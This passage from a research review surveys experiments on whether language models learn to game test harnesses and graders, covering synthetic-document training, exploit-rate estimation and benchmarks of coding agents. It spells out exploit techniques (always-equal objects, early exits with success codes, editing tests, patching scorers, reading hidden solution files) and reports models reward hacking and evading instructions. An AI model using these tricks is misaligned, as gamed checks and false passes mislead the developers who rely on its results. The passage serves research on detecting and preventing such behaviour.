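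Because most users never see a model in this raw state, Hu and colleagues put the Haiku copies through more realistic post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Some copies had supervised training on example conversations, and others had reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite the test function fell to zero, or so close to zero that the difference could be due to chance. Deceptive behaviour also returned to normal, except that one variant still showed some deceptive reasoning (1.5%, against 0.1% without the documents). However, a rate too small for an evaluation to detect could still matter in a large search.

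Some milder effects remained, including a slight increase in reward hacking and, in some variants, more flattery of users' political views. These effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training uses answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model itself produced. If so, a generator trained on a checker's verdicts may keep tendencies it learned from text.

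Another of their experiments also supports this. They took copies that hardly ever reasoned about reward after supervised training, and trained them further in a toy environment whose grader accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the copies then hacked more, but those trained on the "often hacks" documents also reasoned about reward far more than the rest, so supervised training had apparently suppressed the documents' influence without removing it.

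### Documents that describe the exploits themselves

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, came much closer to testing whether a model can learn a technique from text alone, because their documents described specific exploits that their later prompts didn't mention. The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, were reproducing a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, using models that anyone can download. That study had found that models which learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

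Golechha and colleagues trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing three ways to fool a Python test suite. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before any test runs, or add a configuration file that changes reported failures into passes. This training ran for about 150 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. The models were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. After a short round of instruction training, they went through reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, in an environment where all three exploits worked.

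The models learned about the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models not trained on the documents. But before reinforcement learning, and without a hint in the prompt, they hacked very rarely, while the other models never did.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a similar gap with false facts. Eight models were trained on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, they gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game where the same belief should have guided their choices, they picked the false option only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Asking a generator what it knows about a checker could therefore lead to badly overestimating how often it would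 use that knowledge.

During reinforcement learning, all four Olmo runs (two for each size) went from hacking very rarely to hacking habitually. None of the four GPT-OSS runs learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did when the researchers kept the documents and also described the exploits in the prompt. The Olmo and GPT-OSS results may differ because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training, while the Olmo models had had no post-training. Some other difference between the two families could also explain it.

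Even the Olmo models hacked without hints only after Golechha and colleagues increased the number of answers the model gave to each problem and changed another setting to encourage exploration, presumably because the models still rarely tried the exploits.

The comparison models in this experiment trained in an environment with the exploits disabled. They show what reinforcement learning does when hacking isn't rewarded, but not whether the Olmo models would have found an early exit without having read about one. A small informal project in June 2026 did compare runs with and without such documents, using the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two runs with no documents and no hints never learned to hack, while runs with documents did, at varying rates. This is weak evidence because the runs without documents spent most of their training learning to keep their reasoning short, so they had less opportunity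 to discover an exploit.

The Qwen models also made little use of the exploits described in their training documents, which were exiting early and creating objects that compare equal to anything. When they cheated, they usually copied the expected outputs from the tests into their programs, which was easier because the tests were visible and the problems were simple. The documents seem to have made the models more likely to cheat without determining how they cheated. An auditor who searched only for the documented exploits would have missed most of the cheating.

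Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that text can supply the technique in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained a model on documents describing 52 biases in the models that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also came to exploit the held-out biases more, even though they had removed every example involving those biases from the second stage. The documents must therefore have supplied the knowledge of what the held-out biases were.

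### Exploits in both the documents and the prompt

*Shallow Beliefs*, published in September 2026, aimed to prevent harm from reward hacking rather than to teach it. Earlier work had found that if a prompt presents hacking as acceptable during training, a model can learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. The paper tested whether documents could give the same protection in advance.

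They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The documents present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch loopholes. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail. In this stage, the prompt described two exploits with worked examples: exiting before the tests run and hard-coding the expected outputs.

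With the documents, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. Without them, the model learned to hack more slowly and less reliably, although the runs that did learn reached a hack rate of about 100% by the end. *Shallow Beliefs* attributes the faster start to both factual knowledge of the hacks and the documents' favourable presentation of them. The favourable presentation seems more likely to have mattered here, since the prompt had already explained the exploits to every model.

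The documents also failed to protect the model. Its misalignment scores after it learned to hack, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. Five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. One of the ten measures was already very high before reinforcement learning and may be unrealistic, but the result survives without it:

| Misalignment score, excluding that measure | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
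|---|---|---|
| Llama without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama with the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

When the documents were included but the loopholes were patched, training raised the score only to 0.334. Most of the increase therefore required both the documents and the hacking.

In conversation, the model seemed to have absorbed the intended message. It described reward hacking favourably, even when another model argued against it over several turns, and it approved of hacked answers from its own training. A developer who relied on interviews would have concluded that the documents had worked, but their effect on later training was the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

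Another experiment tested an association that the model didn't already have. About 19,000 documents claimed that models which hack their rewards also prefer consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter morally. The documents and training in reward hacking each had little effect on the model's ethical reasoning alone, but together they made its answers markedly more consequentialist. An evaluation before reinforcement learning could easily have missed this, and could also miss an exploit that a generator has read about but hasn't yet had a reason to use.

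### Whether a warning also teaches the exploit

People often write about exploits to warn others, but the warning may have no effect on a model trained on the text. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that present a claim as false can still learn to treat the claim as true, which they call negation neglect.

The Qwen project applied the idea to exploits. It took the documents used by Golechha and colleagues, added notices at the start and end presenting the contents as false, and trained another set of copies on them. These copies also mentioned the exploits more often than untrained models did. During reinforcement learning, they were about as likely to hack as the copies trained without the notices. There were only two runs per group, and results varied a lot between runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the notices.

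The wording of a denial may matter. In informal experiments reported on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on models. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert rebut it, significantly reduced belief in its claims. gabeorosan had guessed that these framings would work better because similar text appears in training data, while a bare denial attached to a long, detailed document is unusual.

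Other evidence suggests that text about bad behaviour can discourage it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the "never hacks" documents were about reward hacking, yet they reduced it in all but the smallest model. They also raised reward-seeking reasoning in XL from 0.5% to 2.2%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to documents that recommend following the user's intent as the best way to get reward.

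Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much larger benefit. They had models choose between two options in difficult situations, one aligned with human intentions and one misaligned. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well in such situations lowered the rate to 9%. Many of these documents show the system considering the bad option and rejecting it. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%.

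These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate a warning's factual claim from its advice. In a typical bug report, the author explains that an exploit works and implies that nobody should use it. Negation neglect doesn't directly apply, because the author doesn't deny that the exploit works. A model will probably learn the technique from the report whatever the author's attitude. Learning not to use it would change the model's tendencies rather than its knowledge, and the encouraging results on tendencies come from text in which an AI system faces a choice and chooses well. Release notes and issue trackers rarely contain such text. So I expect ordinary warnings about a checker to teach the exploit and do little to discourage its use, but none of these experiments tested accurate bug reports.

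### Large doses, late in training

The main doubt about synthetic document finetuning is that it trains a model on far more text about a subject than ordinary pretraining would. Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 documents on three exploits, an average of over 20,000 each. By contrast, a bug in a proof assistant's kernel might get a release note, an issue page and a few forum threads. Hu and colleagues count the volume of text as a key limitation of their study, and acknowledge that placing all the documents at the end of pretraining makes the claims in them artificially prominent.

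Some evidence suggests that smaller amounts of such text can also change a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues saw a change at their first checkpoint, after roughly 14 million tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* reports a test in which only 1% of the documents in the mix, or about 1,500, were synthetic. The model's misalignment before reinforcement learning was slightly higher than with the full set. But with one corpus, MacDiarmid and colleagues found no initial misalignment after the same dilution. These experiments did not measure how often a model would use an exploit after reading about it in a handful of pages.

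The timing of the text could matter as much as the amount. Work by Tice and colleagues comes closest to testing this in pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text. For some models, synthetic documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the text throughout. Other models saw far fewer of these documents, about 500 million tokens, and only near the end of training.

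Spreading documents about bad behaviour throughout training raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. There was no increase on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. In models that had not yet had post-training, both kinds of document had a larger effect when added late in training than when spread throughout it. An experiment that adds text at the end may therefore overstate the effect of the same text spread through the corpus.

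After post-training, the model that had read about bad behaviour throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But some of their other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in misalignment. The order of training may thus affect whether these documents raise or lower misalignment, and the effect of adding them late can't simply be scaled down to predict the effect of adding them early.

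Tice and colleagues' documents concern AI misbehaviour in general, and their tests ask the model to choose between two described actions. No published study appears to have varied descriptions of exploits in pretraining and then measured whether the model used them. Such an experiment would be expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, yet the resulting models were too weak for realistic tests with tools, and a model able to attack a proof assistant would have to be much larger. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts, the stage at which the Olmo models began hacking.

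An experiment that needs fewer resources could at least separate knowledge of a particular flaw from a general readiness to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a suitable design. Researchers train two copies of a model on matching sets of documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then measure how far each copy's behaviour follows the preferences in its documents.

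For exploits, one copy could be trained on documents saying that an early exit fools test harness A, and the other on documents saying that it fools harness B. Both copies would then write programs for both harnesses, with no hints in the prompt. If each copy tried early exits mainly on the harness its documents described as flawed, it would have learned where a particular checker errs, and the argument for limited search fails when a generator has that kind of knowledge. If both copies tried early exits equally often on both harnesses, the documents would only have made them more likely to cheat in general. The coding experiments above can't distinguish these cases, because they didn't vary which checker the documents described as flawed.

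## Measuring how often a starting model produces an exploit

Experiments that add documents to a model's training show how text can change its behavior, but a team about to run a particular model against a particular checker needs to know how often that model produces exploits before any training on the checker's verdicts. The obvious way to measure this is to draw many samples from the model and count the exploits.

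### Why a rare exploit needs many samples

Counting exploits in a sample works badly when they are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if the probability is far below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero. A zero doesn't show whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. But if the true rate were $3/n$, only about 5% of tests with $n$ samples would contain no exploit, so a test with none suggests a rate below $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in a million this way takes three million samples.

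The test therefore needs many more samples than the search itself. Suppose a team plans to draw 1,000 proposals and wants fewer than 0.01 exploits among them on average. The rate must then be below one in 100,000, and showing that takes 300,000 test samples with no exploits. Drawing that many samples is feasible for a small model that writes short answers, but not for an agent that works for hours on each proposal.

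Propensity also varies from prompt to prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gave each prompt its own elicitation probability, the chance that an output sampled from it shows the behaviour. If the model answers $n$ prompts once each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few prompts with unusually high $p_i$ often account for most of the risk, and a small test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the ten highest values in a small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But those forecasts covered instructions for making dangerous substances, and exploits of a checker may not follow the same curve.

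When an exploit is a short fixed string, researchers can compute the probability the model assigns to it instead of sampling outputs and counting how often it appears. Lyu and colleagues found that these probabilities predicted which strings a model would learn to exploit about as well as sampled counts did.

Exploits in code take many forms, which makes it harder to measure how often a model produces them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a method called importance sampling while training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits. The researchers began the model's reasoning with words that steered it towards an exploit, then counted how often it produced one. They scaled the count down according to how unlikely the model was to begin that way by itself. At the first checkpoint, this gave an estimated rate of three in a billion. Plain sampling found two exploits in about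 10,000 attempts, so the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 100,000.

The method failed because it relied on the model reasoning about cheating before it cheated. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 35 followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". In those cases, the model had apparently been trying to solve the problem and had written code that the flawed checker happened to accept. Underestimating the exploit rate is worse than overestimating it in a safety test, so a team that needs a reliable rate still has to count exploits.

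### Predicting which exploit a model will learn

Lyu and colleagues tested whether such counts, taken before reinforcement learning, predict what a model will exploit during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judging model compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward.

The study considered 14 families of exploit that other researchers had already published. These include a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" alone, a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The seven judges differed widely in which of these they accepted. xVerify accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the brace on 84.7% of problems and almost none of the other strings.

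For each judge $j$ and family $f$, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts that family's string. The propensity $\hat{p}_f$ comes from 4,000 samples, 16 on each of 250 problems. Their product, $r_{j,f} = \hat{p}_f \cdot \mathrm{FPR}_{j,f}$, is the exposure defined earlier. A training step contains 256 responses, so $256\,r_{j,f}$ is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Exposures below are given per step. In one run, the model produced the brace in 2.46% of responses and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, for an exposure of about 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, but the model produced it in only 0.66% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.5. The model learned to exploit the brace first.

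The original model hardly ever produced any of these strings, so Lyu and colleagues raised the rates with the fine-tuning described earlier, which mixed exploit strings into the model's own correct answers. They made three starting models and rotated the doses of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% so that each exploit family received a different dose in each model. The judges' false-positive rates were the same for all three models, so differences between the models had to come from their propensity to produce the exploits.

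The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps, and three of them started from a model without any exploit strings. A family counted as exploited once the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

| Score taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited family highest (of 12) | AUROC (24 core runs) |
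|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited family has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. By this measure, the false-positive rate predicts exploitation nearly as well as exposure does, because a family that the judge always rejects can't succeed however often the model tries it. Propensity matters more for choosing among the families that the judge accepts. In five of the 12 runs, the first family exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

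The 12 runs share only three starting models, so their results are not fully independent. Six further runs reduce this problem because each has its own starting model. Each used only two exploit strings, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how easily it could be exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. On hard problems, the model in training learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one.

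### When exploitation starts

Across the 12 runs, exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a family with half the exposure took about twice as long. By then, each exploited family had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. If a model needs a few hundred rewards to learn a habit, the exploit that earns rewards fastest at the start will usually become a habit first.

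Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those that the base model solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, some families had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread. Much of this follows from how training compares the answers to each problem, here in groups of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group, each accepted answer gets a weight of

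$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted out of eight, and about 0.5 if six are accepted. Over the first ten steps, accepted exploits on hard problems had on average about 2.6 times the weight of those on easy problems. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

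Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one exploit family blocked by a rule, as if someone had patched that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next winning family in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure predicted that the fake system notice would win, but the notice never spread and a different family won. This failure is explained by the fact that an exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. The judge accepted the notice on only 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% of ordinary answers it accepted at the start.

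In two of these runs, the blocked family was the original winner, and blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a family with low exposure before training but a higher false-positive rate later displaced the winner.

Comparisons between whole training runs give less consistent results. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems with exploitable tests, and measured starting rates with up to 1,024 samples per problem. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. Drawing more answers per problem brought that point forward, and the order of the problems also affected the timing.

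These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within a single run. The starting rate in *SimHack* also includes attempts that earn no reward, which makes it closer to propensity than to exposure. But one finding is a problem for exposure, which counts rewards without measuring how far each one generalises. In an environment where programs had to pass only a few visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were common at first, and programs with the expected answers written in were much rarer, yet the second kind took over. A likely reason is that writing in the answers works on every problem, while a lucky mistake on one problem doesn't help on the next.

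### Too rare for training, common enough for search

Before adding any exploit strings, Lyu and colleagues sampled the base model eight times on each of 21,845 problems. Of these 174,760 responses, 19 (about one in 9,200) belonged to one of the 14 exploit families.

In a training step of 256 responses, that gives an exposure of at most

$$256 \times \frac{19}{174{,}760} \approx 0.028,$$

even if the judge accepts every one. The lowest exposure of any family that the model exploited in the main runs was 1.92, about 70 times higher. In 300 steps, the base model would collect about eight rewarded exploits, when the exploited families had needed at least 234. Extending the fitted relationship between exposure and timing would put the start of exploitation at around step 10,000, though this is far outside the range of the data. As expected, none of the three runs without exploit strings led to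 exploitation.

A search doesn't need hundreds of successes, because a single accepted exploit can be enough to do harm. Among 10,000 plain samples from the same model, the expected number of exploit responses is 1.09, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{19}{174{,}760}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.66.$$

A count of 19 is small, so the true rate is uncertain. Allowing for chance variation, the probability could be anywhere from about 48% to 82%.

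If a judge accepted 63% of these responses, the chance of at least one false accept would be about 50%. With xVerify's limit of 0.4%, that chance would be below 0.5%. Neither a training run free of exploitation nor a small test gives much reassurance about a later search with the same model. A test of 4,000 samples was enough to find every family that could win a training run, but the same test on the base model would have about a 65% chance of finding no exploits.

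The count doesn't show why the model produced the 19 responses. It might have recalled the strings, since they had been published, but a malfunctioning model can also produce a lone brace or a line of gibberish. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an otherwise identical model trained without the published strings.

The rate probably won't be the same for other generators and checkers, because it comes from one small model and these exploits require only that the model output a short phrase. A larger model might produce stray braces less often but be able to exploit a test harness in many more ways. For a proof assistant, the relevant rate is how often the model writes a complete, working exploit, which could be far lower than how often it starts one.

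### How few demonstrations are enough

Lyu and colleagues raised propensity on purpose, but it can also rise by accident. *Countdown-Code* uses a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

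To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, nearly 190, had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, and it seems to have done so when it couldn't find a legitimate solution. A developer who filtered solutions by test results alone would also have kept the ones that cheated.

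Two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Several others learned to hack when they were fine-tuned first, although they almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model almost never hacked throughout training, so the examples must have been responsible. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even with the examples. For the models that did, a quick test after fine-tuning would probably have missed the danger.

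The demonstrations seem to have taught the models a particular way to hack, as well as making them more likely to hack. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always rewrote the test, while a 3B model that had learned to hack without demonstrations changed the target. On a separate set of programming problems, the fine-tuned models instead wrote the expected outputs into their programs. Among the 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that used this kind of cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

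Text about any one flaw is a minute share of pretraining data, so it matters whether models respond to the number of examples or to their proportion. *Countdown-Code* reports that proportion matters. In a set of 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% generally made hacking appear earlier. But with the total fixed, a higher share also means more cheating examples, so this test alone can't separate the two effects.

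Comparison with the main experiment gives weak evidence that the proportion of cheating examples matters more than their number, at least for this small model. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing nearly 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. In contrast, Souly and colleagues (2025), studying deliberately poisoned training data, found that a roughly constant number of examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. If that also holds for exploits in larger models, a low proportion of exploits in pretraining text would offer little protection.

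### Models that can exploit a checker but usually don't

Two models can be equally good at finding exploits but differ greatly in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with exploitable checkers, covering 26 types of exploit. The exploits range from inserting a particular comment to altering the test inputs while the program runs. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering half of the types, then tested them on the other half.

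| Exploit rate on types not in training | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | below 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

A test that asked GPT-OSS and Qwen to cheat would rate them as equally dangerous, but in normal use GPT-OSS exploited the checker at least five times as often. The difference may also affect later training, because smaller Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects this is because Qwen's tendency to hack doesn't spread easily from one problem to another.

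For a limited search, the rate that matters is how often the model produces an exploit under the prompt the team will actually use. The rate when the model is asked for an exploit is still worth measuring, because it shows roughly how far a change of prompt could raise the first rate. Neither rate measures recall, because every problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit without ever having read about the flaw. Measuring recall would require removing the hints.

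These experiments also differ from ordinary pretraining. Lyu and colleagues, *Countdown-Code* and EleutherAI all raised propensity with demonstrations, in which the model sees the exploit as the answer to a problem, whereas most pretraining text about flaws only describes them. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-OSS models on descriptions, and even with reinforcement learning the models never learned to hack until the prompt described the exploits too. After training on EleutherAI's demonstrations, GPT-OSS 20B used new types of exploits without being asked and without reinforcement learning. The two setups differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, and EleutherAI's hints made its exploits easier to find. Still, a fine-tuning set with 1% demonstrations probably raises propensity much more than the same amount of description in pretraining text. Some pretraining text also contains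 demonstrations, including the files in Coq's test suite that trigger its known bugs.

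## Test suites: what coding models do when tests can be gamed

A test harness often runs the submitted program in the same directory or process as the tests, so the program can interfere with its own evaluation. Coding models do this in a fairly small number of ways, most of which have been described publicly. Exploits are therefore easiest to observe in test suites, but it is hard to tell whether a model recalled an exploit or reached it by one of the other three routes.

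### How a harness reaches its verdict

The harness loads the submission and the tests, calls the submitted code with chosen inputs, and compares each output with the expected one. It then reports the result, often through an exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops. By convention, zero means that nothing went wrong. In training or benchmarking, a scoring function turns this report into a reward or a mark. Each step relies on an assumption that the submitted program may be able to break:

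| Step | Assumption | Kind of trick |
|---|---|---|
| Load the tests | The tests are the ones their author wrote | Edit or delete tests, or redefine the function that runs them |
| Call the program | It treats test inputs like any other inputs | Recognise the visible inputs and return the expected answers, or count the calls and answer accordingly |
| Compare outputs | "Equal" has its normal meaning | Return an object defined to equal everything |
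| Report the result | A run that ends without an error has finished | Stop early with a success code |
| Compute the score | The scoring function and the clock are intact | Replace one of them |

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gathers reports of models that overwrote tests, deleted assertions, patched scoring functions and forced early exits. *ImpossibleBench* describes other exploits, including objects that compare equal to anything and code that counts how many times it has been called. It also cites a case where OpenAI's o3 replaced a timing function to fool the scorer.

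These tricks require different amounts of information. To special-case test inputs, a model must first read the tests or learn about them from error messages. An early exit requires only that the harness relies on the exit code, so a model could try it without seeing the tests or the harness. An early exit attempted against a hidden harness would therefore be better evidence of prior knowledge than a special case written for a visible test.

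### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench. A language model altered the tests, either by changing one expected value or by adding a copy of an existing test with a different expected result. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the real fix or an empty patch could still pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

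When one value in the tests was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 and o3 each divided their cheating among four methods: editing tests, special-casing, creating objects that always compare as equal, and counting calls, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats.

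Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt asked for a program that both followed the specification and passed all the tests. No program could do both, so the highest rates partly measure which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys. Letting agents give up and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

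The agents could see everything they needed to cheat, so the results mostly support the run-time route. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, which also fits this route. Models can't special-case tests they can't see, but returning an object that compares equal to everything might still have worked. If the models had recalled such general tricks and tended to try them blind, some cheating should have survived. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but left the other methods available.

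Newer models still cheat on these tasks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on *ImpossibleBench*, and all four cheated on 78–100% of the tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark for this behaviour, so a model's cheating rate means little unless we know which tasks it was measured on. The figures for the newer models also don't establish that cheating has become more common since 2025, because changing the prompt alone greatly changed GPT-5's cheating rate.

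### Shortcuts that researchers planted

An agent can't pass contradictory tests honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead used text games that models could solve honestly, and added shortcuts. Each model got a small simulated file system containing a hidden solution file and the game's source code, with a deliberately added bug. Software flagged any use of either, so no human or model had to judge whether a run was a hack.

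Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules lowered it, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered it further, but some hacking remained. Threats had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when told that their existence depended on winning.

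In a larger comparison, twelve models on average read the hidden solution in 12.7% of trajectories and exploited the planted bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug 28% of the time. The researchers wrote the bugs for this benchmark, so the models presumably hadn't read about them and had to notice them in the source code or run into them during play. Games are simpler than test harnesses, but this is fairly direct evidence that current models can exploit a flaw without having read about it.

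In another experiment, three models kept their memory over ten consecutive games of Wordle. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. The argument for limited search assumes that every draw has the same chance of producing an accepted exploit. That assumption fails if the draws share a memory, even when nobody updates the model.

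*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* carries the method over to realistic work. It adds a folder called "admin", containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks, and records every access to those files. Each model attempted the tasks under five prompts, with these hack rates:

| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
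|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that may exist | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The second row is closest to ordinary use, where a developer can forbid cheating in general but doesn't know which flaw to name. Four of the models hacked about half as often with that warning as without it, while Gemini hacked more often. Under the most specific ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

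The first row probably overstates the inclination to cheat. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, and an agent that lists the contents of its working directory will find them. Claude Opus 5 said in one final report that it had read the reference solution, and it offered to redo the work without it. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, which looks more like early exploration than a last resort after honest failure. However, agents hacked more on harder tasks. In all of these cases, the agents read the files at run time, so they didn't need to know from pretraining text that benchmark authors leave solutions lying around, though they may have learned it there.

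### What training on verdicts adds

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models. In each pair, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, the second model is the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. Both models in a pair were pretrained on the same text, so the comparison fills in the last row of the earlier table of observations.

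Over eight settings, the models gamed their instructions 32% to 170% more often (in relative terms) after this training. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. One coding setting used programming problems with a single wrong test, much as *ImpossibleBench* does. Differences in ability could account for part of the increase, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to be able to cheat. Pretraining text alone can't explain a change between two models that share it, though it may have supplied the first samples of gaming.

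Helff and colleagues studied a shortcut that does not alter the tests or the harness. In their tasks, a model is given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing each eastbound train, just as code can pass tests by special-casing the visible inputs.

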